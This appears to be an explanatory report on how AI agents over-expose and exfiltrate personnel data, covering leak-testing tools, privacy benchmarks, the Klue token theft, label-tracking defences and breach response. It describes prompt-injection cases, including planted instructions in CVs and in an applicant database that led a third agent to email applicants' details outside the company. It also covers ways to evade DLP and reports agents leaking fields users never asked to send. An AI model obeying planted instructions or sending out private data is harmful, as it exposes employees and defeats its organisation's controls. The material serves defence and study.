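AgentRaft first maps which tools can pass data to which others. It compares the type of data each tool function returns with the types the others accept, then asks a language model to discard pairs whose types match but which make no sense together. In the resulting graph, for example, "read payroll record" leads to "send email". For four test agents with 233 functions, human annotators identified 720 real links. AgentRaft found 653 of them and added 42 that did not exist. AgentRaft does not test any path that depends on one of the 67 links it missed.

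Next, AgentRaft writes prompts to test each path from a tool that retrieves data to one that sends data out. Before writing a prompt, it divides the fields of a test record into those the user will ask to send and those the user won't mention, so the user's intention is known exactly. A language model then turns the path into a natural request, such as the one to the auditor. AgentRaft uses five prompts per path, and 93% of them made the agent follow the intended path.

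Finally, it runs the prompts and compares the data that left the source with the data that reached the recipient. A model checks for values that the agent reworded or combined on the way. Three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) then vote on whether the task needed each field that the user had not asked to send. A field counts as over-exposed if at least two of them vote no, and one such field in any of the five runs flags the path.

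### What AgentRaft found

Lin and colleagues measured AgentRaft's accuracy on controlled agents they built with simulated versions of popular tools. AgentRaft flagged 319 of 474 paths, and human annotators confirmed that 295 of those were real problems, a precision of 92.48%. Precision doesn't measure how many problems AgentRaft missed. Lin and colleagues don't report that figure for the whole system because nobody can list every prompt that might cause over-exposure.

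The reported coverage of 98.68% with 150 prompts means that AgentRaft found 75 of 76 over-exposing paths in one office scenario. AgentRaft itself had found all 76 in a larger run, and people had then confirmed them. The test shows that a small number of prompts can find nearly everything a larger number does, but it doesn't measure how many paths both runs missed, so it doesn't supply the missing figure. Prompts written without the graph found no more than about 20% of the same paths, even after 300 attempts, so the graph clearly makes testing more efficient.

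Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. AgentRaft reported over-exposure in 759 (32.48%) of the 2,337 paths that the agents completed at least once. People inspected only a sample of these cases. If AgentRaft was as precise here as it was with the controlled agents, about 700 of the cases were real, or 30% of the paths.

Every test gave the agent a record with extra fields and a way to send them, so that figure isn't the share of everyday requests that leak data. The tools were also simulated, and all five agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of the models their makers normally supply. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Code leaks data when it runs on Claude.

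The software around the model makes a large difference to over-exposure. The share of prompts that led to over-exposure ranged from 11.67% for Claude Code to 33.60% for Codex, although both used the same model and tools. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents differ in how much retrieved text they keep, summarise or forward. A buyer who knows only which model an agent uses can't predict how often it will over-expose data.

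### What a vote by models can get wrong

Having three models vote reduced errors. In a sample from the office scenario with 168 over-exposed fields and 95 necessary ones, GPT-4.1 alone missed 22 over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged eight necessary ones. The three models together missed three and wrongly flagged four.

A vote helps only if the models make different mistakes, and here they mostly did. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect the vote to miss about six fields and wrongly flag about five, given each model's error rates, which is slightly more than it did.

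Three models can still all be wrong if they lack the same fact. Suppose a pension provider's contract requires each new joiner's tax number. None of the models has seen the contract, so all three may call the number unnecessary. They may also accept a date of birth because pension forms usually ask for one, even though this provider identifies people by employee number. The annotators in the study judged the fields from the prompts and the agents' logs, so the test could not reveal such errors. An organisation can reduce these errors by giving the models its task statements, including what each recipient needs.

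The vote can also leak private data. Sending a real payroll email to GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 for checking would give the employee's bank details to three more third parties, because each model comes from a different company. The field names, with the values blanked out, are usually enough for the check, as they are when a model reviews alerts.

### When the user's intention is the problem

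Under the formula, data the user intended to send never counts as over-exposed. If a payroll officer asks an agent to email a colleague's salary to a friend, and the agent sends only that, the measured over-exposure is zero. The disclosure is still wrong, but explaining why requires a standard other than the user's wishes.

The most widely used standard is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set out in 2004. Under this standard, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting where it takes place. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the sender passes the information to the recipient.

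For example, an employee gives HR a doctor's note to get sick pay and expects HR to keep it confidential. If an agent attaches the note to a message to her team leader about next week's rota, it shares the same information with someone outside HR and breaks that confidentiality. The team leader needs to know that she will be away until Thursday, so the agent could have sent the date without the diagnosis.

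A sensitivity label can't distinguish the two flows, because the note is equally sensitive in both. To apply the idea, a monitoring team needs to know who received the data and for what purpose. It also needs the organisation's norms in writing, because without them a model's judgements are only guesses based on what is usual elsewhere.

### Benchmarks of agents' discretion

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies contextual integrity to office work. In each of its 125 cases, an agent has to look up information and send something to a particular recipient, such as a superior or an outside partner. In the standard version, the search returns four items the recipient needs and four whose disclosure to the recipient would violate privacy norms. HR records make up 15.6% of the sensitive items, and financial records 13.8%. All the data is synthetic.

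They tested nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from 2025. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Cases with at least one sensitive item disclosed | Needed information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to reason about roles and each item | 22.1% | 84.9% |
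| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears to leak the least, but it passed on only about half of the information recipients needed. An agent that sent nothing would get a perfect privacy score, so a supplier's leak rate means little without a measure of whether the agent did its job.

GPT-5 disclosed more sensitive information when users gave ordinary instructions to be thorough and stressed that the task was important. When users also listed sources to consult without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of cases with a violation nearly doubled, and the agent passed on less of what the recipient needed. Models generally leaked more to people inside the company than to outsiders, and more to superiors than to subordinates. Checking only the messages that leave the company would therefore miss many of the failures.

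A model decided what counted as disclosed, and it agreed with human judges in 83% to 91% of cases. The gap between the two privacy instructions in the table is therefore too small to be a reason to prefer either one.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested data minimisation by giving agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the software development platform GitLab. In one task, the user supplies a conversation and asks the agent to comment on a proposed code change. The conversation also mentions that a colleague called Rachel will soon be absent, and the agent included this in its comment. With default settings, most agents leaked irrelevant sensitive data in 12% to 46% of tasks. These rates are now old, as the models came from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 generations.

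*PrivacyFlow* criticises AgentDAM for counting any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who receives the data. Telling Rachel's manager about her absence would count the same as telling the public. This makes AgentDAM simpler to score, but less suitable for HR work, where the recipient often determines whether a disclosure is acceptable.

Both benchmarks tested whether privacy instructions help, with different results. In AgentDAM, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that instructions with worked reasoning cut leaks significantly and barely affected the agents' performance. In CI-Work, such instructions left violations above 20% and made GPT-5 omit more of the needed information. This is probably because AgentDAM's sensitive details are background facts that an agent can easily leave out, while CI-Work mixes sensitive details with relevant material in long documents. Personnel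 files and email threads are usually more like CI-Work's documents.

Another option is to filter the data before the agent sees it. *GapLeak* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, which uses a second model to pass on only the information that the current task requires. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried a simple filter of this kind with GPT-4o and found it ineffective. The filtering model has to make the same difficult judgement as the agent, so it may do no better. Where data comes in named fields, a connector that discards the unneeded ones is more reliable. Free text has no such fields, so a filtering model may still be worth testing there.

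A benchmark can also miss data that an agent sends to a tool before giving its final answer. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) therefore checks the logs of simulated tools for private data that the agent needed for one step of a task but also sent to a tool that had no use for it. For example, an agent might need an employee's bank account number to make a payment, then copy it into the description of a calendar event.

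None of these tests shows that asking an agent about privacy is a good substitute for watching it work. Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that models appear more discreet when asked whether a disclosure is appropriate than when carrying out a task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes the same gap in earlier work. Even if an agent explains the company's privacy policy perfectly in a supplier's demonstration, the buyer should still check what information it puts in emails.

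Newer models won't necessarily do better. In CI-Work, larger versions of GPT-4.1 passed on more of the needed information but also leaked more, and making GPT-5 reason for longer reduced violations only slightly.

### Leaks through pictures and settings files

Most of these tests look for text in messages, forms and tool calls, but agents can also expose data in screenshots. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that coding agents posted internal screenshots, including billing records, on GitHub, where developers share code. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) adds that the images exposed customer records and unreleased features.

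A screenshot, like a tool that returns a whole record, can include more than the task needs. A developer may want to show one button, but the screenshot also includes every customer name on the page, and software that checks only text will not detect them. An organization can extract the text from images and check it, or require agents to take screenshots only of test systems with invented customers.

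Agents can also pass on secrets through saved files, such as settings and transcripts, which a check on outgoing emails would miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves information in a local settings file so that it doesn't have to ask for the same approval twice. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in older versions of repositories, shared settings files and transcripts of agents' conversations.

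The coding assistant that exposed passwords and HR tokens would be a closer parallel to the payroll email. According to Udinmwen, it repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. But the report's headline presents the leak as the assistant's own admission, so confirming it would require a log.

### Testing before release

The easiest precaution is to draw the map of tools and look for paths that should not exist. If a leave assistant can read personnel files and send external email, but its task never involves outsiders, the owner can remove the email tool. Lin and colleagues suggest using AgentRaft's graph this way before releasing an agent.

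A tester can check the remaining paths by planting distinctive invented values, as in the test of log completeness, but this time in every field of an employee record, including the bank account number. A text search of everything the agent sends will then find exact copies, so a model is needed only to recognise reworded data. Some of the test requests should ask the agent to be thorough, because such requests made GPT-5 leak more.

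The tester should run each request several times, because an agent may send the right fields once and the whole record the next time. If the agent sends the bank account number in none of 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it does so in fewer than 1% of such runs. The tester should repeat these tests after every update, as with the logging tests.

Computing costs are low. AgentRaft took about half an hour to write, run and check 150 prompts, and used 1.15 million tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $2.30. People's time costs far more. At five minutes each, the 319 paths that AgentRaft flagged would take one person almost 27 hours to check.

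### Checking live traffic

Checking real requests is harder because nobody has marked in advance which fields the user intended to send. The software has to infer this from the request, which may be as vague as "send the auditor what she needs for March."

The delay and computing costs are manageable. In AgentRaft's tests, voting took about 0.9 seconds longer per prompt than a single judge, which is acceptable for an email. The full process used about 7,700 tokens per prompt. If 2,000 of an organisation's 50,000 daily sessions send something to another person, checking those at the same rate would use about 15 million tokens a day, or $31 at the assumed price.

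False alarms are the bigger problem. Across all four scenarios, the vote wrongly flagged 16 of 332 necessary fields, or about 5%. If a legitimate message contains five necessary fields that the user didn't name, and the errors are independent, the message has a 22% chance of being wrongly flagged. Automatically blocking every flagged message would soon make the agent unusable.

For regular transfers, the owner can list the fields that each recipient may get, such as names, start dates and employee numbers for the pension provider, and software can block everything else without a model's judgement. A model can check the less predictable messages. If it finds a restricted field that seems unnecessary, the agent can show the user the field and ask whether to send it. The user usually knows what she meant, but she will stop reading these questions if they appear too often. The agent should therefore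 not ask about harmless fields such as job titles.

Lin and colleagues also propose checking live traffic against the graph and raising an alert for possible prompt injection when a sequence of tool calls falls outside it. They did not test this. Because AgentRaft missed 67 of the 720 genuine links, some alerts would flag legitimate work. An attacker could also steal data along a path the graph allows, and disguise the data so that a check for familiar fields misses it.

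## Detecting and blocking exfiltration

Accidental disclosures tend to follow patterns that an organisation can find by testing. Exfiltration is harder to stop because the person behind it can switch methods when one fails. The two main methods are prompt injection and stealing an access token that belongs to an agent or an integration (a standing link between two companies' systems). A stolen token lets the attacker bypass the agent and every check built into it.

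### When prompt injection becomes dangerous

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text. Suppose an AI agent summarises CVs for a hiring manager. An applicant can include a passage written for the agent, and the model may treat it as a request from the manager. If it does, the applicant can act through the agent's account in the company's systems without having one of their own.

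The threat model in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, is an attacker who can alter data that the agent's tools fetch and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Data can leave this way only if one session combines three things:

- private data
- content that an outsider could have written
- a channel through which information can get out

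Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the recruitment agent can't send anything outside the company, a planted instruction may still distort its summary of a CV, but it can't deliver the other applicants' details to the attacker. The whole session matters because text stays in the agent's context. An agent that reads a CV and opens a salary file twenty minutes later in the same conversation has met two of the three conditions.

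A gateway can guard against exfiltration without judging whether any text is malicious. It tracks whether the agent has read private data and outside content during a session. Once the agent has read both, the gateway blocks outgoing calls or asks a person to approve them. The drawback is that a lot of ordinary work involves reading both and then sending something out, such as answering a customer's email using the customer database.

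EchoLeak, a June 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a crafted email make the assistant send data out. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Newer models resist many of these attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models on 949 cases with planted instructions. Without extra defences, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. But these were standard attacks. The paper cites a large study in which people adapted their attacks to the model and had some success against every frontier model they tried.

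### Outgoing channels and their signals

Email is the obvious way out, but most tools that write, share or fetch something can carry data.

| Channel | How data can leave | Signal to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The reader is an outsider, or the answer contains a link that carries data | Restricted fields, or links to unfamiliar sites |
| Email and chat | The agent writes to an outside address | A recipient the organisation has never written to before |
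| Web requests | The address the agent requests contains the data | Unfamiliar sites, or unusually long addresses |
| Shared files | The agent changes who can open a file | A new public link or outside guest |
| Other tools | The agent copies data into a calendar invitation, support ticket or code repository | Long or sensitive text in a field that normally holds a few words |

Tools that seem only to read data can also send it out. Costa and colleagues point out that a web search may have effects an outsider can see, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics. An agent whose email tool has been removed can therefore still send data out if it is free to open any web page.

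An answer can leak data even when only an employee sees it. If the chat application automatically loads images or link previews from outside sites, displaying the answer can send data out in a web request. The agent made no tool call, so the gateway has no record of the request, and the only trace may be in the company's network log. Switching off automatic loading from unapproved sites removes this channel with little downside.

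### How DLP matches content

DLP software can search outgoing data for patterns, known values or copied passages.

A pattern describes the form of the data. A rule for payment cards might look for 16 digits and then apply the Luhn check, a checksum that genuine card numbers pass. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the check removes most order numbers and other false matches. Salaries have no such structure, since 48,000 could be a salary, a budget or a number of visitors.

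Exact matching compares outgoing text with values from the organisation's own records, usually stored as hashes. It can recognise a particular employee's bank account number and ignore everyone else's. Fingerprinting does something similar for documents, for example by hashing every overlapping sequence of five words in a redundancy plan. A 1,000-word plan has 996 sequences, and someone who pastes a 100-word paragraph from it into an email copies 96 of them.

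All three methods depend on the text staying much the same, and language models are very good at changing it. "Leeds closes in March and about forty people will go" reveals the redundancy plan but shares no five-word sequence with it. A translation changes nearly every word. Encoding changes the characters, so neither patterns nor fingerprints match until the software decodes the text.

DLP software can decode common formats before checking, and a long string that isn't readable language is suspicious. For summaries and translations, a language model can judge whether a message discusses redundancies, but it will raise more false alarms than exact matching. DLP is still worth using for account numbers and whole files, which are harmful in bulk and easy to recognise, but it is weak protection for a secret that fits in one sentence.

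### The Klue breach

DLP on an organisation's own email and web traffic cannot detect or block the theft of data directly from the source system. Attackers stole data this way from customers of Klue, which makes software that helps sales teams track competitors. Customers connect Klue's Battlecards product to systems such as Salesforce, using access tokens that Klue holds.

According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, an attacker called Icarus broke into Klue's systems in June 2026 and stole these tokens. Icarus used them with automated scripts to copy customer data in bulk from Salesforce, including business contacts and support case details, then tried to extort money from the victims. More than a dozen companies confirmed that they were affected.

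No AI agent decided to send anything. The attacker had valid tokens, and Salesforce returned records just as it would have to Klue.

Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. FINRA names a compromised service-account credential. Huntress (2026), a security company whose Salesforce data was stolen, describes a credential left over from an abandoned prototype. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* came later, after the security firm CrowdStrike examined Klue's systems. According to the summary, the attacker used a compromised GitHub token to insert code into Klue's integration service, and the code collected the customers' tokens. This account is probably the most reliable, although it is Klue's own summary and CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker obtained the GitHub token.

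The queries looked different from normal traffic in several ways. The right-hand column below is partly inferred, because none of the published accounts includes a log of the integration's ordinary activity.

| Feature | Attacker's queries | What to expect from the integration |
|---|---|---|
| Types of record | Almost everything the token could reach | The few types the product uses |
| Volume | Page after page of results, for hours | Small, regular updates |
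| Errors | Bursts of failed requests | Few, since the developers have tested the queries |
| Software name | A generic Python script, "5238" or blank | The same name each time |
| Network address | Unfamiliar hosting companies | Klue's own servers |

Huntress found that virtually all the malicious requests went to Salesforce's query interface, and nearly 900 of them came from software that identified itself as a Python script. The attacker seems to have exported everything they could access. One stolen file, from a payment integration that Huntress had installed but never used, contained almost no data.

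The failed requests are a particularly useful signal. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) traces them to queries on tables that were too large, that required a filter, or that the account had no permission to read. A working product has little reason to make such requests, but someone exploring an unfamiliar system will make many.

*Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026), a report from the security company ReliaQuest, describes extraction that ran at a varying pace for almost 24 hours. In at least one customer's system, it included a burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so that burst could have fetched up to two million records. An alert for volume above the integration's baseline, the kind that might have helped WorkOS, would very probably have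 fired.

Datadog saw the first activity on 11 June. Klue learned of it the next day, when Salesforce reported suspicious activity. On 13 June, Klue sent customers a general alert that did not identify who was affected. Extortion emails reached Huntress staff on 16 June. Customers had to check their own Salesforce logs to find out sooner whether they were affected.

McCabe and Feminella recommend accepting an integration's token only from known network addresses. This would have blocked queries the attacker sent from its own machines. It might not have blocked everything, because according to Klue's summary, the activity Salesforce noticed came from Klue's integration service, whose address customers would have approved.

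A company can also limit the loss by keeping sensitive data out of the connected system. HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws, does not allow its customers' vulnerability data in Salesforce. Its *Security Advisory* confirms that the attacker copied HackerOne's sales records, but the company's preliminary investigation found no sign that anyone had accessed the vulnerability data.

### Comparing the defences

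| Defence | Against a misled agent | Against a stolen token | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations | Strong | None, unless the source also restricts where queries come from | Data sent through an approved service |
| Rate limits | Slow down bulk theft | Slow down bulk theft, if the source system enforces them | Small, well-chosen thefts |
| Canary records | Reveal broad copying | Reveal broad copying | Theft of particular records |
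| Human approval | Strong if people read the request | None | Requests approved out of habit |
| Label tracking | Strong | None | Data with missing or wrong labels |

A list of approved destinations is the best starting point for an agent with a narrow task. A payroll agent may need to send data only to the bank, the tax authority and the pension provider, so software can block all other destinations. The list should identify the exact recipient or account. If it includes a whole file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and receive the data. The agent must not be able to add to the list, because an attacker could plant an instruction to do so.

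Rate limits should count records rather than requests. At 2,000 records per request, a limit of 20 requests an hour still allows 40,000 records, enough to copy a personnel database of 12,000 employees more than three times. With a limit of 100 employee records an hour, copying the database once would take five days, which would give the monitoring team time to notice. This limit would not protect a single sensitive record, such as the chief executive's salary.

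Canary records produce few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Suppose an organisation plants 20 invented employees among its 12,000 real ones. An attacker who copies the whole database will open all 20. One who takes 1,000 records at random has about an 82% chance of opening at least one, and one who takes 300 has about a 40% chance. An attacker who looks up a particular director will almost certainly not open any. Scheduled jobs that read every employee's record have to exclude the canaries, or payroll will trigger the alarm every month and may try to pay the invented employees.

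DLP software can also search outgoing messages for the invented employees' bank account numbers, as in the tests before release. Finding one in an outgoing email shows that data is leaving, whereas opening an invented employee's record shows only that someone read too widely.

Human approval can stop a transfer that every automatic check has missed, but Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue and of attackers who talk users into agreeing. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest matching the level of approval to the risk. An agent could read non-sensitive data without asking but request a quick confirmation before changing something in the user's own files. Sending an email or a payment would need stronger approval. The approval screen should show the recipient and data taken from the tool call. If it shows the agent's description instead, a misled agent may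 describe the theft as a routine report.

### Tracking labels from source to destination

Unlike DLP, which inspects a message's contents, information-flow tracking follows where those contents came from. Software labels data when the agent reads it, applies the same label to anything the agent derives from it, and checks the label before each outgoing call. A translated summary of a salary file keeps the file's label, so an attacker can't evade the check by rewording the data.

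FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two items, A and B, the stricter label wins:

permitted readers of the result = readers of A ∩ readers of B

the result is trusted only if A and B are both trusted

Before an agent sends data, FIDES can require that every recipient be permitted to read it and that the decision to send it not depend on untrusted data. For example, if a payroll officer and the finance director may read a payroll file, and the payroll officer and an outside auditor may read an email thread, only the payroll officer may receive a summary of both.

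A simple agent soon gets stuck under these rules, because reading one outside email makes its whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the model that plans the work only the variable's name. The planning model can use a separate model with no tools to summarise the email, then send the summary on without reading it. An instruction planted in the email may spoil the summary but can't change who receives it.

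Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced that to 21. Enforcing the rules as well reduced it to zero, after the researchers discounted three cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when no attack was present.

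| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Compared with the unprotected agent, however, the average completion rate across the four groups falls from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the advantage over the basic agent under the same rules grew to 16 points.

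Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. One model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. Another model, without tools, processes whatever the program retrieves. A planted instruction can change a value or affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a step. CaMeL also tracks the origin of each value and can block an email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

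Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They give no figure for an unprotected agent, and the reference they cite for the number leads to an unrelated paper, so the figure is little help in judging how much CaMeL's protection reduces task completion. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

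Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a more useful measure. They tested five models, with and without CaMeL on every agent, on tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but only by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning without seeing the data.

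They also found a gap that matters to any HR department with several connected agents. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. CaMeL protected each agent separately, so the agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But when the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, the data lost its untrusted status. The third agent treated the entire request as its user's instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

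The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the data keeps its labels. In the tests with planted instructions, average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. On the shared tasks, the extra protection lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. These tests ran without any rules about who may receive which data, so although they show that attackers could not add steps to a plan, they don't rule out a planned email containing the wrong data.

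The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists other systems that extend the approach. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive parts of a tool call, and NeuroTaint tracks that influence through language models as well as ordinary code.

Every system that tracks labels needs those labels to be correct. The permissions in an HR database can supply them, but if a bonus spreadsheet sits in a folder shared with "everyone except external users", the system would label it as readable by the whole company. Label tracking also doesn't stop some indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the order of an agent's tool calls may infer a little about the data behind them. It makes sense for most organisations to start with the few agents that meet all three conditions for a dangerous prompt injection and can't do their job without meeting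 all three.

### Repeated, nearly identical questions

An attacker can also collect information in pieces too small for any of these defences to detect. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes signals for 14 kinds of threat, including this one. In its example, an attacker sends a customer support agent 10,000 slightly different prompts and reconstructs a confidential tax audit from the answers.

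The proposal's main signal is the similarity between prompts in a session, which software can measure with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, "Does my colleague earn more than £50,000?" and the same question with £55,000 are one substitution apart. A long run of such small distances suggests that someone is probing. Another signal is a user who repeatedly comes close to a usage limit without reaching it. The proposal also recommends watching for unusually broad searches that seem designed to retrieve as many documents as possible.

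Zhang and colleagues designed the similarity signal to detect people extracting a model's training data, but the same pattern appears when someone probes records that an agent can look up. The paper argues for monitoring but does not test the signals, so it gives no false-alarm rate. That rate could be high, because a payroll clerk with a good reason to ask the same question about 40 employees, changing only the name, would also produce very small distances between queries.

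The clerk asks about 40 people, while someone trying to work out a colleague's salary asks about one person repeatedly. Counting the questions about each employee distinguishes the two cases. This also works when the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or rewords each one, which increases the Levenshtein distance between them.

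## Investigating an alert and deciding whom to notify

Sixty near-identical questions about one colleague's pay are enough to raise an alert, but the count doesn't show whether the agent answered them or whether the person asking works in payroll. Someone has to find out, sometimes within hours, because legal deadlines can start once the organisation is reasonably sure that personal data has gone somewhere it shouldn't have.

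### The steps, in order

1. Preserve the logs. Export the entries from the source system, the gateway and the agent's trace, and suspend automatic deletion. Keep the copies where neither the agent nor anyone under investigation can edit them.
2. Pause the agent or revoke its tokens.
3. Establish whose authority it used: the signed-in user's, a service account's or its builder's. Until then, nobody should accuse the person whose name is in the log.
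4. List the records and fields it read, starting with the source system's log. If that log omits the fields, assume the agent read every field its permissions allowed.
5. Find where the output went. Check chat windows, channels, emails, other tools and saved transcripts, and list both the people who could open the output and those who did.
6. Identify the cause, such as loose permissions, a careless model, a planted instruction or a stolen token.
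7. Decide whom to notify.
8. Correct the permission, then repeat the original request with invented records to check that the correction works.

The investigation can take weeks, and notification deadlines may pass before it ends. Whoever decides on notification should therefore hear about a serious alert on the first day, even if the cause is still unknown.

Investigators who repeat the request on live data to see what it returns expose the records a second time and add new entries to the log they are trying to read. The agent may also behave differently on the second run, so the result proves little about the first.

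### Stopping the agent too early or too late

If the team stops the agent too early, the team can lose the session's context, which some products don't save, and may never learn where the agent was about to send the data. Stopping the agent can also cause damage. For example, if a payment agent stops after instructing the bank but before updating the ledger, those payments will be missing from the accounts. An attacker who notices the interruption may switch to another stolen token that nobody is monitoring.

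Waiting does more obvious harm, because an agent that reads 100 employees' records a minute adds 3,000 people to the investigation in half an hour. An agent can also make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

A good compromise between stopping the agent and preserving evidence is to remove its ability to send or change anything, save the open session, and then revoke its tokens. If data is already leaving, the team should revoke the tokens immediately and accept the loss of evidence. Pausing the agent does not stop someone who has stolen its token. Revocation may not take effect immediately either, because in many systems a token keeps working until it expires, often about an hour later, unless the source system also blocks it.

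### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and needed | The payroll agent reads everyone's bank details for the monthly run | Close the alert and adjust the rule that raised it |
| Permitted but excessive | The leave assistant reads sickness absences but shows only a leave total | Narrow the permission and record the decision |
| Internal exposure | A team leader sees a colleague's salary | Treat it as a personal data breach and assess the risk |
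| Disclosure outside | An auditor receives an employee's bank account number without needing it | Treat it as a breach, assess the risk and try to recover the data |

It is better to classify the records individually than to classify the incident as a whole. Suppose an agent read 300 employees' records. The task required 12 of them, another 40 appeared in a message to the wrong team, and the remaining 248 never left the agent's context. Each group gets its own finding, and the decision about whom to notify mainly concerns the 40 records sent to the wrong team.

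The second outcome is the easiest to assign by mistake. The leave assistant's answer may contain only a total while its saved transcript contains the sickness absences. If colleagues can open that transcript, the team has to check whether any of them did.

### Whether reading alone is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" that data. Access counts only if it is unauthorised and results from a breach of security, but no person needs to have seen the data.

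Some cases are fairly clear. If an agent finds an administrator's saved password and uses it to open a closed salary file, that is unauthorised access through a failure of security, even if the agent discards the file without showing it to anyone. If a payroll agent reads bank details to run payroll, there is no breach.

The hard case is a leave assistant that reads sickness absence records because its permissions allow it to, but shows them to nobody. One view is that no breach has occurred, because the assistant is the organisation's own software, used access the organisation gave it, and did not bypass any controls. Reading too much may violate the principle of data minimisation, but this does not by itself create a duty to notify anyone.

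The other view is based on the difference between permission and authority. A nurse who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity has a valid login but no authority to look. If the leave assistant's task statement excludes sickness data, its access to that data was arguably unauthorised too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives this view some support. Its Guidelines 9/2022 on breach notification describe unauthorised or unlawful processing broadly enough to include any processing that violates the GDPR.

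The first view seems stronger if the data stayed in a session that the organisation has since deleted, because no person learned anything from that session, whereas the nurse learned something about her neighbour. The Board also stresses that a breach is a type of security incident, so an infringement of the GDPR is not automatically a breach. The first view is weaker if the agent stored the data in a memory that it uses to answer other people's questions, or sent it to a model provider that has no contract to process it. The guidelines don't discuss AI agents, and a regulator could take the stricter view.

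The answer matters less in practice because organisations don't have to notify the authority of a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 33(5) still requires them to document it. Recording a borderline case and the reasons for the decision takes little effort and meets that requirement whichever view is correct.

Internal exposure is more clearly a breach. The Board's guidelines give data sent to the wrong department as an example of a confidentiality breach. If the organisation can trust the recipients to delete the data, the consequences may be less severe, but the breach has still happened.

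### Deadlines and what starts them

| Rule | Who receives the notice | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected, if a high risk to them is likely | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | Without undue delay |
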